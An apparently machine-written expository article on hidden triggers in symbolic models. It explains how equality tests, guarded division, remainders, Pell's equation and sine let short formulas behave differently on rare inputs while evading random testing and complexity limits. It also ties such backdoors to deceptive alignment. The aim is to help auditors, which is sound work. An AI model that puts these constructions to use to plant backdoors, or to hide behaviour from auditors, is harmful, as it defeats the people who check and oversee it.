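# Language primitives that let formulas and programs carry hidden triggers

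## Symbolic models and what a hidden trigger in one looks like

A symbolic model is a formula or short program, written in a fixed language, that maps inputs to outputs. For example, the formula 3a + 5b is a complete model that takes two numbers and returns a third. Neural networks store what they have learned in a large number of numerical weights, which nobody can read as a statement about the task. A formula of twenty symbols fits on one line, so people who need to know why a model gives its answers have turned to symbolic models, hoping to audit them by reading.

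Whether reading a symbolic model is enough to understand its behavior depends on the operations its language supplies. Some operations let a short formula follow one rule on almost every input but depart from it on a rare few that ordinary tests are unlikely to include. The condition those few inputs meet is a hidden trigger.

### How a search produces a formula or a program

Symbolic regression is the search for a formula that fits data. Ordinary regression fixes the shape of the equation in advance, say a straight line, and adjusts only its numbers. Symbolic regression also searches over the operators and their order (Desmond, *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, 2025). *Turning Time Series into Algebraic Equations* (2026) divides the methods into four families: brute-force enumeration, genetic programming, sparse regression and deep learning.

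Genetic programming is the most common method. The software scores a population of random formulas on the data, then breeds new formulas from the good ones by altering one part of a formula or swapping branches between two. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) describes PySR, an open-source library that extends this loop by simplifying formulas with algebra and tuning their numerical constants with a standard optimiser. PySR returns the most accurate formula it has found at each size. Brute force can do better on small problems. Desmond reports a benchmark of 100,000 points from an unnamed curve, on which an exhaustive search returned y = 0.3989 × 0.6065^(x²). That is the bell curve of the normal distribution, with 1/√(2π) and 1/√e rounded to four digits. *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (2026)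 uses a newer method, training a transformer to read what a simulated agent perceived and did, and to write a short symbolic policy that approximately matches the agent's behaviour.

Program synthesis does the same with code instead of equations. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had a language model write Python functions to stand in for parts of other language models. They scored each draft against the behaviour it was meant to copy, showed the model the draft's best and worst cases, asked for one revision, and kept whichever version did better on held-out data. They favour programs because code can be read and formally verified.

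The appeal of symbolic models differs by field. *VERaiPHY* (2026) notes that in physics, understanding a relation may matter as much as predicting from it. In medicine, a model's advice may need a justification, and Aldeia (2025), in *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression*, cites a readable scoring equation, derived from patients' health records, for predicting treatment-resistant hypertension. The simplest case is a linear formula, which *Turning Time Series into Algebraic Equations* counts as fully interpretable because each coefficient gives the contribution of one input.

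All of these searches score a candidate by its behaviour on the available data, so two formulas that differ only on inputs outside that data get the same accuracy score. If one of them has an extra term, a penalty on size favours the other, but it doesn't stop a person from writing the longer formula by hand and passing it on.

### The running example

Let a and b be whole numbers of 32 bits, so that each lies between 0 and 2^32 − 1, or about 4.3 billion. The ordinary rule is 3a + 5b, computed exactly. A grammar is the set of rules that say which operations and constants a symbolic model may use and how they may combine. The ordinary rule needs only a grammar with addition, multiplication, the two variables and whole-number constants. Each single operation is a primitive. Now add one more primitive, an equality test written [a = c], which is worth 1 when a equals c and 0 otherwise. The grammar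 then admits this model:

3a + 5b + 1000·[a = 2718281828]

The model returns 3a + 5b for every value of a except 2718281828, where the result is 1000 too high. The coefficient of a still reads 3, but it doesn't describe what the model does at that value.

Trigger density is the share of inputs, under a stated distribution, that meet the trigger condition. If a and b are uniformly random, the density here is 2^-32. Multiplying by a second test, [b = 3141592653], lowers it to 2^-64. Density depends heavily on the distribution. The trigger [a = 0] also has density 2^-32 under uniform inputs, but it might fire every day in a database that records missing values as zero.

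An expression tree is a formula in which each intermediate result is used only once, so a result needed twice must be written out twice. A program with named results can store a result and reuse it. With multiplication as the only operation, a tree for a^8 needs seven multiplications and eight copies of a, whereas a program can set s = a·a, then t = s·s, then return t·t, using three multiplications. Each further line doubles the exponent, so 32 lines reach a^(2^32), and the matching tree would have over four billion leaves. Rebuilding means constructing a primitive that the grammar leaves out from primitives that it keeps. For example, if a grammar omits absolute value but keeps negation and maximum, |x| is still available as max(x, −x), so removing an operation from the list of primitives does not always remove it from the language.

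The VC dimension of a family of models is the size of the largest set of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. The family of all tests [a = c], one for each c, has VC dimension 1, because for any single input some member returns 1 and another returns 0, but no member returns 1 on two different inputs. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) points this out for the same family in a more general setting. Although its VC dimension is very low, the family contains about four billion different triggers, each of density 2^-32.

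### Why random tests miss it

If a tester compares the model with the ordinary rule on N random inputs, the chance of hitting a trigger of density p at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^N, or about pN when pN is small. A million tests therefore have about a 0.00023 chance of finding a trigger of density 2^-32. An even chance takes about three billion tests, which a fast computer can manage for a formula this small. For the two-variable trigger of density 2^-64, an even chance takes about 1.3 × 10^19 tests, or some 400 years at a billion tests per second.

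If a million tests show no deviation, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the density is below about three in a million. Within that bound, the model could still misbehave on nearly 13,000 values of a.

### Rarity is not difficulty

The trigger in the running example is still easy to find. Anyone who reads the formula can see the number 2718281828 and try it, and software can do the same. *DART* (Godefroid, Klarlund and Sen, 2005), a paper on automated software testing, begins with the statement "if (x==10)" and a random 32-bit x. A random test has one chance in 2^32 of entering the branch. The paper's tool instead uses a solver, software that searches for an input satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions or proves that none exists. In the paper's worked example, a function crashes when x differs from y and 2x equals x + 10. The first run used x = 269167349 and did not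 crash. The tool recorded that 2x had differed from x + 10, reversed that condition, and used the solver to find an x that met the new condition. The solver returned 10, and the second run crashed.

Inputs this rare can also be very hard to find. Suppose we replace the equality test with [a·b = M], where M is the product of two different 32-bit primes. Only two inputs satisfy it, the primes in either order, so the density is 2^-63. Finding them requires factoring M, which a computer can do almost instantly for a number of this size. But if a and b have 1,024 bits each, no publicly known method can factor a well-chosen M in a practical amount of time. A reader could still understand the condition and know that a trigger exists, but couldn't produce an input that sets it off.

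A trigger's rarity, the length of its formula and the difficulty of finding it from the formula can therefore vary separately. How well sampling works depends only on rarity. The difficulty of finding the trigger from the formula depends on the primitives. For example, when a program multiplied two unknown inputs together, the tool that Godefroid and colleagues built used the actual values from the current run instead and could no longer guarantee completeness. How the formula's length relates to rarity depends on whether someone chose where the trigger falls.

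### What a chosen trigger costs

A counting argument connects chosen triggers to description length. A chosen trigger is one whose location was picked in advance. A model's description length is the number of bits needed to write it down, including the digits of its constants.

There are 2^k bit strings of length k, so the number of strings of at most L bits is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^L = 2^(L+1) − 1. Each string describes at most one model. Consider models that follow the ordinary rule everywhere except on a single n-bit input, the trigger. There are 2^n possible triggers, and fewer than 2^(L+1) of them belong to a model that can be described in at most L bits. If someone draws a trigger at random, the chance that any such description gives a model with that trigger is below 2^(L+1−n). For the 64 bits of a and b together, descriptions of at most 53 bits cover less than one trigger in a thousand.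 A model with a randomly chosen n-bit trigger therefore takes about n bits to describe.

The argument is standard in the theory of Kolmogorov complexity, which studies the length of the shortest description of an object. Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, uses it to show that at most 1% of n-bit strings have a description more than seven bits shorter than themselves. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) shows that more than three quarters cannot be shortened by more than two bits, and that this bound still holds when the reader already has some other information. Knowing the ordinary rule beforehand therefore does not shorten the description of a random trigger. A richer grammar does not shorten it either, because the argument counts descriptions regardless of the language they are written in.

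A trigger that fires on many inputs takes fewer bits to aim. If it fires on a share p of them, hitting a randomly drawn input takes about log2(1/p) bits, so a trigger of density 2^-10 needs about ten bits whatever the width of the input. This estimate is for random inputs. Some inputs have shorter descriptions, and an attacker who will settle for any rare input can pick one of those. For example, the number 2718281828 consists of the first ten digits of e, so a language with e and rounding down could write it as the whole part of 10^9·e.

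Christiano and colleagues, then at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), include the random draw in their definition of a backdoor, the usual name for a deliberate hidden trigger. In their formal game, the attacker learns the trigger input only after fixing the original function. An attacker who could also choose the input could take two functions that agree almost everywhere and pick an input where they differ. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* acknowledges that the work is motivated by a different concern, deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well in training and badly once it finds clues that training is over. That trigger would not be drawn at random, and the counting argument does not apply to it.

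### Triggers that nobody chose

An extreme case from number theory is gcd(n² + 3, (n + 1)² + 3), where gcd is the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers. It is 1 for n from 1 to 5, but at n = 6 the two numbers are 39 and 52, and their gcd is 13. Any common divisor of the two numbers also divides their difference, 2n + 1. Since 4(n² + 3) = (2n + 1)(2n − 1) + 13, it must also divide 13. The gcd is therefore 1 or 13, and it is 13 exactly when 13 divides 2n + 1, which happens at n = 6 and every 13th n after that.

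With the exponent changed to 17 and the added number to 9, gcd(n^17 + 9, (n + 1)^17 + 9) equals 1 for every positive n until n reaches a particular 52-digit number, about 8.4 × 10^51, where it equals a 52-digit prime. Frenkel and Pelikán (2016) discuss this result in *On the greatest common divisor of the value of two polynomials*. The mechanism is the same, with the resultant, a whole number computed from the coefficients, in place of 13. When the resultant is prime, the gcd exceeds 1 only on one remainder class. Vardi and Wagon list the exceptional values of n in *A010034*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. These values are spaced at intervals of that prime, so their density is one in 8.9 × 10^51, or about 2^-172.6.

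The symbolic model 3n + gcd(n^17 + 9, (n + 1)^17 + 9) equals 3n + 1 on every input that anyone will ever sample. The trigger's location is not written in the formula, and a reader would have no reason to suspect that there is a trigger. It is easy to find with the right mathematics, and the encyclopedia entry includes a few lines of code that compute the first exceptional n from the resultant. However, the writer of the formula cannot directly choose where the trigger falls. This one is far outside the range of a 32-bit input, and the writer would have to search other exponents and constants for one that falls somewhere useful.

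### Why counting nodes misses the cost

Most symbolic regression software measures a formula's length by counting its nodes, which are its operations, variables and constants. By default, PySR counts the nodes in the expression tree "regardless of each node's content", as Cranmer puts it. His example, (3.2 + x₁), has size 3, and would still have size 3 if the constant had a thousand digits after the decimal point. Users can replace this default with their own measure. Aldeia finds no consensus in the field on how to measure complexity, and describes an alternative that assigns a weight to each kind of operator and multiplies the weights down the tree. This penalises nesting, but the length of a constant still has no effect.

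Desmond calls the usual choices "largely arbitrary" and proposes description length instead. A formula of k nodes drawn from n kinds of symbol takes k·log₂(n) bits for its structure, plus log₂(c) bits for each whole-number constant c. The table applies this measure to the models above, using six kinds of symbol for each. A real file would need a few more bits to mark where each constant ends.

| Model | Nodes | Description length | Trigger density |
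|---|---|---|---|
| 3a + 5b | 7 | 22 bits | no trigger |
| 3a + 5b + 1000·[a = 10] | 13 | 51 bits | 2^-32 |
| 3a + 5b + 1000·[a = 2718281828] | 13 | 79 bits | 2^-32 |
| 3a + 5b + 1000·[a = 2718281828]·[b = 3141592653] | 17 | 121 bits | 2^-64 |
| 3n + gcd(n^17 + 9, (n + 1)^17 + 9) | 17 | 60 bits | 2^-172.6 |

The two models with 13 nodes differ by 28 bits, all of them in one constant. If a were a 1,000-bit number, the test [a = c] could single out any one of 2^1000 values and the model would still have 13 nodes. Limiting the number of nodes therefore doesn't limit how rare a chosen trigger can be, provided the grammar accepts constants of any length. Limiting description length does limit the rarity of randomly chosen triggers, because each halving of the density takes roughly one more bit. But it doesn't prevent triggers like the one in the last row, where 60 bits achieve a rarity that would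 require more than 170 bits for a chosen trigger.

An auditor using Desmond's full formula has to make one change, which is to count every digit the model stores for a fitted real-number constant. The original formula counts only as many digits as the data can determine, so digits that matter only on a trigger absent from the data would add almost nothing to the total.

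## Equality tests, comparisons and branches

The trigger in the running example comes from a single equality test, written in square brackets, which equals 1 if the test is true and 0 if it is false. Kenneth Iverson introduced the convention of giving tests these values in the early 1960s, in the book that led to the programming language APL, and Knuth argued for the square brackets in *Two Notes on Notation*. Because the result is an ordinary number, a formula can add it, multiply by it or use it as an exponent.

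### Joining conditions

One equality test gave the running example a density of 2^-32, and multiplying that test by a second one lowered the density to 2^-64. Multiplication acts as "and" because the product of two tests is 1 only when both hold. Testing another 32-bit input adds four nodes (a multiplication, an equality test, a variable and a constant) and can lower the density by another factor of 2^32.

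The densities multiply only if the conditions are independent. If a database always stores the same number in a and b, then [a = 10]·[b = 10] fires exactly as often as [a = 10] alone, and [a = 10]·[b = 11] never fires.

An equality test can also compare two inputs without using a constant, so an auditor who looks for suspiciously long constants will find none. The test [a = b] uses three nodes and holds for 2^32 of the 2^64 input pairs, a density of 2^-32. The test [a·a = b] uses five nodes and holds for only 2^16 pairs, a density of 2^-48, because the square of any a above 65,535 doesn't fit in b.

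### Whole numbers, real numbers and machine numbers

If a is a real number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the test [a = 0.5] has probability zero, because a single point has no length. Random testing will never find this trigger, but anyone can set it off by typing 0.5.

Computers store only finitely many numbers. *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning* (Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart, 2025) models these numbers as a grid of evenly spaced fractions and treats two functions as indistinguishable if they agree at every grid point. If all grid points are equally likely, an equality test again has a positive density, equal to one divided by the number of grid points.

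The usual floating-point formats space their numbers unevenly because they keep a fixed number of significant digits. In the 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers are 2^-24 apart between 1/2 and 1, and about 2^-53 apart near one billionth. If software draws a real number uniformly between 0 and 1 and rounds it to this format, a trigger at 0.75 has density 2^-24 and one near one billionth has density 2^-53. Many random number generators instead pick one of 2^24 evenly spaced values. They never return most of the very small numbers, so a trigger placed on one of those has density zero in testing but may still fire in use.

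Rounding can also make a trigger more common. The 32-bit floating-point format can represent every whole number only up to 2^24, about 16.8 million. Near 2.7 billion, its numbers are 256 apart, so the constant 2718281828 rounds to 2718281728. If the software also rounds a to this format before comparing, 257 values of a pass the test instead of one, and the density rises to about 2^-24.

### Rebuilding an equality test

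A grammar can still express equality tests when its designer leaves out the equality operator. PySR's list of ready-made operators has no equality test, but it includes four inequalities, "and", "or", a branch, maximum, minimum, absolute value, sign and powers. Users can combine these in several ways to test equality, or add an equality operator by writing a custom function.

At either end of the range, a single inequality can replace an equality test. For non-negative whole numbers, [a < 1] means the same as [a = 0], and for 32-bit numbers [a > 4294967294] is true only at the largest value. Both inequalities have three nodes, like the equality test. The table gives substitutes that work for any constant c. PySR's branch, cond(x, y), returns y if x is above 0 and 0 otherwise.

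| Primitives used | Formula for [a = c] | Nodes | On real inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | [a = c] | 3 | exact |
| Division, with x/0 defined as 1 | 0/(a − c) | 5 | exact |
| Power and absolute value | 0^abs(a − c) | 6 | exact |
| One inequality and absolute value | [abs(a − c) ≤ 0] | 6 | exact |
| Two inequalities | [a ≤ c]·[a ≥ c] | 7 | exact |
| Sign and absolute value | 1 − abs(sign(a − c)) | 7 | exact |
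| Minimum and absolute value | 1 − min(1, abs(a − c)) | 8 | fires partly within 1 of c |
| Maximum and absolute value | max(0, 1 − abs(a − c)) | 8 | fires partly within 1 of c |
| Branch and absolute value | cond(1 − abs(a − c), 1) | 8 | fires fully within 1 of c |
| Division, with x/0 defined as 0 | 1 − (a − c)/(a − c) | 9 | exact |
| Maximum alone | max(0, 1 − max(a − c, c − a)) | 11 | fires partly within 1 of c |

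Some of these formulas write c twice, which adds about 31 bits to the description length when c is 2718281828. A program with named results can store a − c and avoid most of the repetition.

**Maximum and minimum.** The formula max(0, 1 − abs(a − c)) equals 1 when a = c and falls to zero one unit away on each side, so it works as an equality test on whole numbers. On real inputs, it is also positive for other values of a less than one unit from c. The writer can narrow this range by multiplying abs(a − c) by a large number.

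The same construction matters for neural networks, because many of them use the ReLU function, which returns the larger of 0 and x. Kratsios and colleagues build a test for a single point out of ReLU units, and for one input it needs at most 23 nonzero parameters. The network's weights are one step more precise than its inputs, so it can fit a spike between neighbouring grid points. They also show that adding such spikes together, one for each possible input, can reproduce any function on the grid exactly, though the network then grows with the number of possible inputs.

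**Zero to a power.** Zero raised to any positive power is 0, and 0^0 is 1 under the usual convention in algebra. In the 1830s Guglielmo Libri used this to write conditions without new notation. Knuth describes Libri's function 0^(0^x), which is 1 when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Libri used it to build a formula for whether one number divides another. Cauchy had listed 0^0 as undefined, but Knuth insists on 1, partly because the binomial theorem fails without it. Most programming languages also return 1, so a grammar with powers usually includes an equality test, even if its designer didn't intend one.

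**Guarded division.** Genetic programming produces many formulas that divide by zero on some input. To keep them from crashing, software often gives x/0 a fixed value, commonly 1. Then 0/(a − c) is 1 when a = c and 0 otherwise. This substitute uses the fewest operations of any in the table and is also the easiest to misread. Someone simplifying the formula by hand would replace 0/(a − c) with 0, which removes the trigger from their copy but not from the model.

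**A chain of conditions.** Suppose the grammar has no arithmetic, and the model receives the 32 binary digits of a as separate yes-or-no inputs. Requiring one digit to have a particular value halves the density, so requiring all 32 reduces it to 2^-32. In binary, 2718281828 has 11 ones and 21 zeros. A chain that tests for this number uses 32 inputs, 31 "and"s and 21 "not"s, which makes 84 nodes. Joining the 21 zero digits with "or" and negating the result once reduces the total to 64. The formula contains no constants, and the trigger's location depends only on which inputs the formula negates. Nested branches can replace the "and"s, since cond(x, cond(y, 1000)) returns 1000 only if x and y are both positive. A decision tree also works this way, testing one condition after another.

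A strict limit on node count could rule out the 64-node chain, but it would have to be very tight to rule out the five-node and six-node substitutes. Replacing equality with guarded division in the running example raises the total from 13 nodes to 15.

The formulas in the table assume that a − c can be negative. Much computer arithmetic instead keeps only the last 32 bits of each result, so 4294967295 + 1 gives 0. Kratsios and colleagues note that this wraparound is standard in digital hardware and in languages such as C. With unsigned 32-bit numbers, a − c wraps to a large positive number whenever a is below c. The comparison [a − c < 1] is then an equality test with only five nodes. The maximum formula stops working, because 1 − abs(a − c) also wraps to a large positive number.

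### A rare trigger with small constants

All the chosen triggers so far have needed a long constant or a long chain to fix their location. A writer who doesn't mind where the trigger falls can do without both:

3a + 5b + b·[a·a = 61·b·b + 1]

This model has 21 nodes, and its largest constant is 61. The condition in brackets is the same as a² − 61b² = 1, an example of Pell's equation. At the solution a = 1, b = 0, the last term is zero because b multiplies it. The smallest solution with b above 0 is a = 1766319049, b = 226153980, where the model's output is too high by 226153980.

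No other pair of 32-bit numbers with b above 0 solves the equation. Each solution is about 3.5 billion times as large as the one before, so the next a is about 6.2 × 10^18, which is beyond the 32-bit limit. The trigger therefore has density 2^-64. The model takes 64 bits by Desmond's measure, including 22 for the ordinary rule. The model with two chosen ten-digit constants had the same trigger density but took 121 bits.

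With 109 in place of 61, the smallest solution with b > 0 is a = 158070671986249, b = 15140424455100. No pair of 32-bit numbers triggers this version. Exactly one pair of 64-bit numbers does, so the density is 2^-128. The node count is still 21.

#### Rounding and wraparound

These densities hold only if the software computes with exact whole numbers. At the solution for 61, a² is about 3.1 × 10^18. The 64-bit floating-point format, which keeps 53 significant bits, can represent only every 512th whole number at that size, so adding 1 to 61b² has no effect. The trigger still fires at the true solution, but it also fires for some pairs that only nearly satisfy the equation. For example, doubling both numbers gives a = 3532638098 and b = 452307960, for which a² − 61b² is 4 rather than 1, but the two sides of the test are equal after rounding. By a simple estimate, about ninety pairs of 32-bit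 numbers pass the rounded test.

Wraparound has a much larger effect. If the software keeps only the last 32 bits of each product and sum, the pair a = 1, b = 65536 sets off the trigger, because b² is exactly 2^32, which wraps to 0, and both sides of the test equal 1. In total, 2^32 pairs pass, because b has to be a multiple of 4 and exactly four values of a work for each such b. Only four of these pairs have b = 0, so the density is almost exactly 2^-32 instead of 2^-64, which makes it feasible again to find the trigger by random testing.

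An auditor needs to know which arithmetic the model will use. Computing 61b² exactly for every 32-bit b requires 70 bits, more than the 64 in an ordinary machine integer.

#### Finding the solution

The trigger is extremely rare under exact arithmetic, but an ordinary computer can find it in seconds. The simplest program checks whether 61b² + 1 is a perfect square for b = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and succeeds after about 226 million steps.

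Continued fractions are much faster. If a² − 61b² = 1, then a/b must be extremely close to √61, which we can write as

√61 = 7 + 1/(1 + 1/(4 + 1/(3 + …)))

Cutting this expression off after each step gives the fractions 7, 8, 39/5, 125/16 and so on. The eleventh is 29718/3805, and 29718² − 61·3805² = −1. The twenty-second, 1766319049/226153980, gives the solution. Joseph-Louis Lagrange proved in the eighteenth century that this method always works when the multiplier is not a perfect square. The denominators grow at least as fast as the Fibonacci numbers, so fewer than fifty steps are enough to find any solution that fits in 32 bits or show that none does. Bhāskara II found the solution for 61 in 1150, using a related method.

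The method is fast because the auditor recognises the equation. *Diophantine Equations over ℤ* (2025) notes that an algorithm can decide whether a given equation of degree two, with any number of unknowns, has an integer solution. No such algorithm exists for polynomial equations in general.

### What polynomial equations can express

A set of whole numbers is computably listable if some program, left running forever, prints every member of the set and nothing else. The primes are listable. If we number all programs, the numbers of the programs that eventually halt are also listable, because a computer can run more and more programs side by side and print the number of each one that stops.

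The theorem of Matiyasevich, Robinson, Davis and Putnam states that polynomials can describe every such set. For any listable set, there is a polynomial D with whole-number coefficients such that a belongs to the set exactly when there exist whole numbers x₁, …, x_k for which

D(a, x₁, …, x_k) = 0

An equation with unknowns can express a condition on a number. For example, a is composite exactly when a = (x + 2)(y + 2) for some non-negative integers x and y. Such equations can also express comparisons. Sun (2026), in *Ten unknowns for Hilbert's tenth problem over the integers*, uses the fact that an integer a is at least 0 exactly when a = x² + y² + z² + z for some integers x, y and z. If a condition needs two equations, D₁ = 0 and D₂ = 0, the single equation D₁² + D₂² = 0 expresses both. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) describes how this method combines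 the steps of a simple computer into one polynomial equation, which has a solution exactly when the computer halts.

Martin Davis conjectured the theorem in 1953. Julia Robinson had shown that the main obstacle was finding a polynomial condition whose solutions grow exponentially, and Yuri Matiyasevich found one in 1970 using the Fibonacci numbers. According to *Undecidability in number theory* (2013), Davis later gave a simpler proof based on Pell's equation. The equation in the example with 61 has the property he needed, since it is quadratic but its solutions grow exponentially.

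The general construction produces enormous polynomials. *A Formal Proof of Complexity Bounds on Diophantine Equations* (2025) reports that any listable set can be represented by a polynomial of degree at most 1.64 × 10^45 with nine unknowns that range over 0, 1, 2 and so on. An expression tree built from addition and multiplication needs at least as many leaves as the degree of its polynomial, so nobody could write out a tree of that degree. A program that names and reuses intermediate results could reach it in as few as 151 multiplications. More unknowns can bring the degree down to four.

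#### What follows for a model that is only evaluated

The theorem is about whether suitable unknowns exist. A symbolic model has no unknowns when it runs. It receives a number for each input, does a fixed series of operations and compares the results, so evaluating [D(a, b) = 0] involves no search.

The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a short formula in a alone can test any listable condition. If P is a nonzero polynomial of degree d in one input, [P(a) = 0] holds for at most d values of a, so it can't pick out the infinitely many composite numbers. The formula [a = (x + 2)(y + 2)] is allowed if x and y are extra inputs, but it fires only when someone supplies the factors along with a.

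A program written in a language with loops could search for the unknowns itself. The search can stop once x and y exceed a when the test is for composite numbers, but it has no computable stopping point when the test is for halting programs, so a model that searched for the unknowns would run forever on some inputs.

The model x₁ + [D(x₁, …, x₁₀) = 0], with ten whole-number inputs of unlimited size, has a trigger exactly when D = 0 has a solution. Sun proves that no algorithm can decide this for every polynomial in ten unknowns, so no auditing tool can correctly determine, for every model of this form, whether a trigger exists. An auditor may still settle many individual cases. The question is easy with a single unknown, because a nonzero solution can't be larger than the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients.

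The difficulty remains when inputs can be fractions. OpenAI proved in 2026 that no algorithm can decide in general whether a polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. *ℤ is diophantine over ℚ with 26 unknowns* (2026) then gave a polynomial condition, with 26 unknown fractions, that holds exactly when a given fraction is a whole number. Limiting the size of the inputs removes the difficulty in principle, because a program can try every combination. But ten 32-bit inputs have 2^320 combinations, far too many to try in practice.

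The theorem also doesn't establish how rare a trigger is. Four pairs of unknowns show that 12 is composite (2·6, 6·2, 3·4 and 4·3). Matiyasevich conjectured that every listable set has a polynomial with at most one choice of unknowns for each member. If that is true, the share of inputs that fire must shrink towards zero as the range of a and the unknowns grows. But *Is there an algorithm that decides the solvability of a Diophantine equation* (2017) notes that the conjecture is more widely known than accepted.

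## Remainders, rounding and periodic functions

The trigger built from Pell's equation needed no constant above 61, but its writer couldn't choose which number would set it off. With remainders, a writer can make any number the trigger and still keep every constant in the test below 30.

a mod m is the remainder from dividing a by m, so 17 mod 5 is 2. The test [a mod m = r] uses five nodes and holds for every m-th value of a, so its density is about 1/m. Because those values are evenly spaced, a tester who tries 1,001 consecutive numbers is certain to set off [a mod 1001 = 885], while 1,001 random tests have a 63% chance. The even spacing disappears if a formula repeatedly multiplies and takes remainders, as random number generators do.

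### Placing a trigger with small remainders

Consider the product of three tests:

[a mod 7 = 3]·[a mod 11 = 5]·[a mod 13 = 1]

A trigger can be set to fire when a number leaves remainder 3 on division by 7, 5 on division by 11 and 1 on division by 13. The smallest positive number that meets the first two conditions is 38. Adding 77 changes neither remainder, so 115, 192 and every further step of 77 also meet them. The eleventh step reaches 885, the first of these numbers that also meets the third condition. Adding 1001, the product of 7, 11 and 13, changes none of the three remainders, so the trigger fires at 885, 1886, 2887 and so on, or once in every 1001 integers.

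By the Chinese remainder theorem, if no two of the divisors share a factor greater than 1, every combination of remainders occurs exactly once in any N consecutive integers, where N is the product of the divisors. If two divisors do share such a factor, their tests can conflict. For example, [a mod 4 = 1]·[a mod 6 = 2] never fires, because the first test requires an odd number and the second an even one.

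The product of the ten primes from 2 to 29 is 6,469,693,230, which is larger than 2^32, so ten remainder tests, one for each prime, match at most one 32-bit number. For a trigger at 2718281828, the remainders for 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19, 23 and 29 are 0, 2, 3, 3, 9, 2, 1, 12, 10 and 4. If these ten tests replace the equality test in the running example, the model behaves as before on every input, but the ten-digit constant no longer appears in it. Other sets of divisors need fewer tests. Nine tests are enough even with no divisor above 23, but using only four or two requires larger divisors.

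| Divisors | Tests | Largest divisor | Nodes in the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19, 23, 29 | 10 | 29 | 59 |
| 5, 7, 9, 11, 13, 16, 17, 19, 23 | 9 | 23 | 53 |
| 255, 256, 257, 259 | 4 | 259 | 23 |
| 65536, 65537 | 2 | 65537 | 11 |
| none, [a = 2718281828] | 1 | – | 3 |

The counting argument still holds. The ten primes allow about 6.47 billion combinations of remainders, or 2^32.6, so the remainders carry 32.6 bits, ranging from one bit for the remainder modulo 2 to nearly five for the remainder modulo 29. This is more than the 32 bits a random 32-bit trigger needs because about a third of the combinations belong to numbers above the 32-bit limit, and a trigger set to one of those would never fire.

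Naming the primes and repeating the operators makes the model longer. By Desmond's measure the whole model takes about 257 bits, compared with 79 for the version with the plain equality test. A limit on the size of constants would exclude the plain version and admit this one, and a limit on description length could do the opposite. An auditor who recognises the pattern can find the trigger by stepping through candidates as in the example with 885, using at most 119 additions for the ten primes.

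### Rounding down and extracting digits

The floor of x, written floor(x), is the largest integer not above x. A grammar with floor and division can also express remainders, because a mod m equals a − m·floor(a/m). It can express equality tests as well, since floor(1/(1 + abs(a − c))) is 1 when a = c and 0 otherwise.

Together, floor and remainder extract single digits. The thousands digit of a is floor(a/1000) mod 10. For 2718281828, the floor is 2718281 and the remainder is 1. In the same way, floor(a/2^k) mod 2 gives a binary digit of a. The chain of 32 yes-or-no conditions from the previous section therefore works even if the model receives a as a single number. The same formula can also retrieve data stored in the digits of a constant.

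The test [a mod 10000 = 1828] depends on a number's last digits and fires at every ten-thousandth number, while [floor(a/1000000) = 2718] depends on the first digits and fires on a million consecutive numbers. If inputs are uniformly distributed, each test fires on between 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 10,000 of them. But if a is a time in seconds since the start of 1970, as is common in computing, the second test is false on every input the model receives today and becomes true for eleven and a half days in early 2056.

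#### Arithmetic without a size limit

Floor is much more powerful when numbers can grow without limit. For example, 101^4 is 104060401. Read in pairs of digits, this is 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, the coefficients of (x + 1)^4. One power has computed all five coefficients, and floor(101^4/100^2) mod 100 extracts the middle one, 6. With wider spacing the method works for any n and k:

floor((2^n + 1)^n / 2^(nk)) mod 2^n

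This is the number of ways to choose k things from n, which a program would normally compute with a loop.

In 1979 Arnold Schönhage showed that a machine that can add, multiply and divide whole numbers of any size, rounding down, can solve the satisfiability problem (whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true) in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the length of the formula. Each operation counts as one step, however large the numbers are. Nobody knows how to solve the problem in polynomially many steps on an ordinary computer. Each squaring doubles the number of digits, so n squarings produce about 2^n digits, and a single multiplication of such numbers does an enormous number of small calculations at once. Rounding down makes it possible to extract the answer.

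On a real computer, every digit takes memory and time. For the largest 32-bit n, (2^n + 1)^n has about 2^64 binary digits and would fill over two million terabytes. With numbers of ordinary size, floor lets a writer extract digits and compute remainders, but it doesn't provide this extra power.

### Sine as a remainder test

The function sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is a whole number. In exact arithmetic, [sin(π·(a − r)/m) = 0] is therefore equivalent to [a mod m = r], so a grammar with sine can express remainder triggers even if its designer left out the remainder and floor operations.

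The exact equality test fails at most of the intended places because of rounding. A computer stores π with an error of about 10^-16, so it computes sin(π) as about 1.2 × 10^-16 instead of 0. The writer can use an inequality instead. With m = 1001, the sine's smallest nonzero absolute value at a whole number a is about 0.0031, so [abs(sin(π·(a − r)/1001)) < 0.001] works. The expression cos(π·(a − r)/1001)^1500000 works without a comparison, because it equals 1 where the remainder is r and is below 0.001 at all other whole numbers.

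Sine also gives very small formulas an infinite VC dimension. In the family sin(ωx), the writer chooses only ω. For the inputs 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, ω = 101π gives sin(10.1π), sin(1.01π) and sin(0.101π), which are positive, negative and positive. Choosing ω = 1011π instead makes them negative, positive and negative. The last digit of ω/π is always 1. A 1 in the tens, hundreds or thousands place makes the first, second or third output negative, and a 0 makes it positive. The same rule works for any number of inputs in the sequence 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, so the VC dimension is infinite. ω/π grows by one digit per input, as the counting argument requires.

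Yarotsky (2023), in *Structure of universal formulas*, proves more generally that the family c·sin(ωx) can approximate any chosen outputs, not only their signs, as closely as desired on any finite set of rationally independent inputs. Numbers are rationally independent if integer multiples of them add up to zero only when every multiplier is zero.

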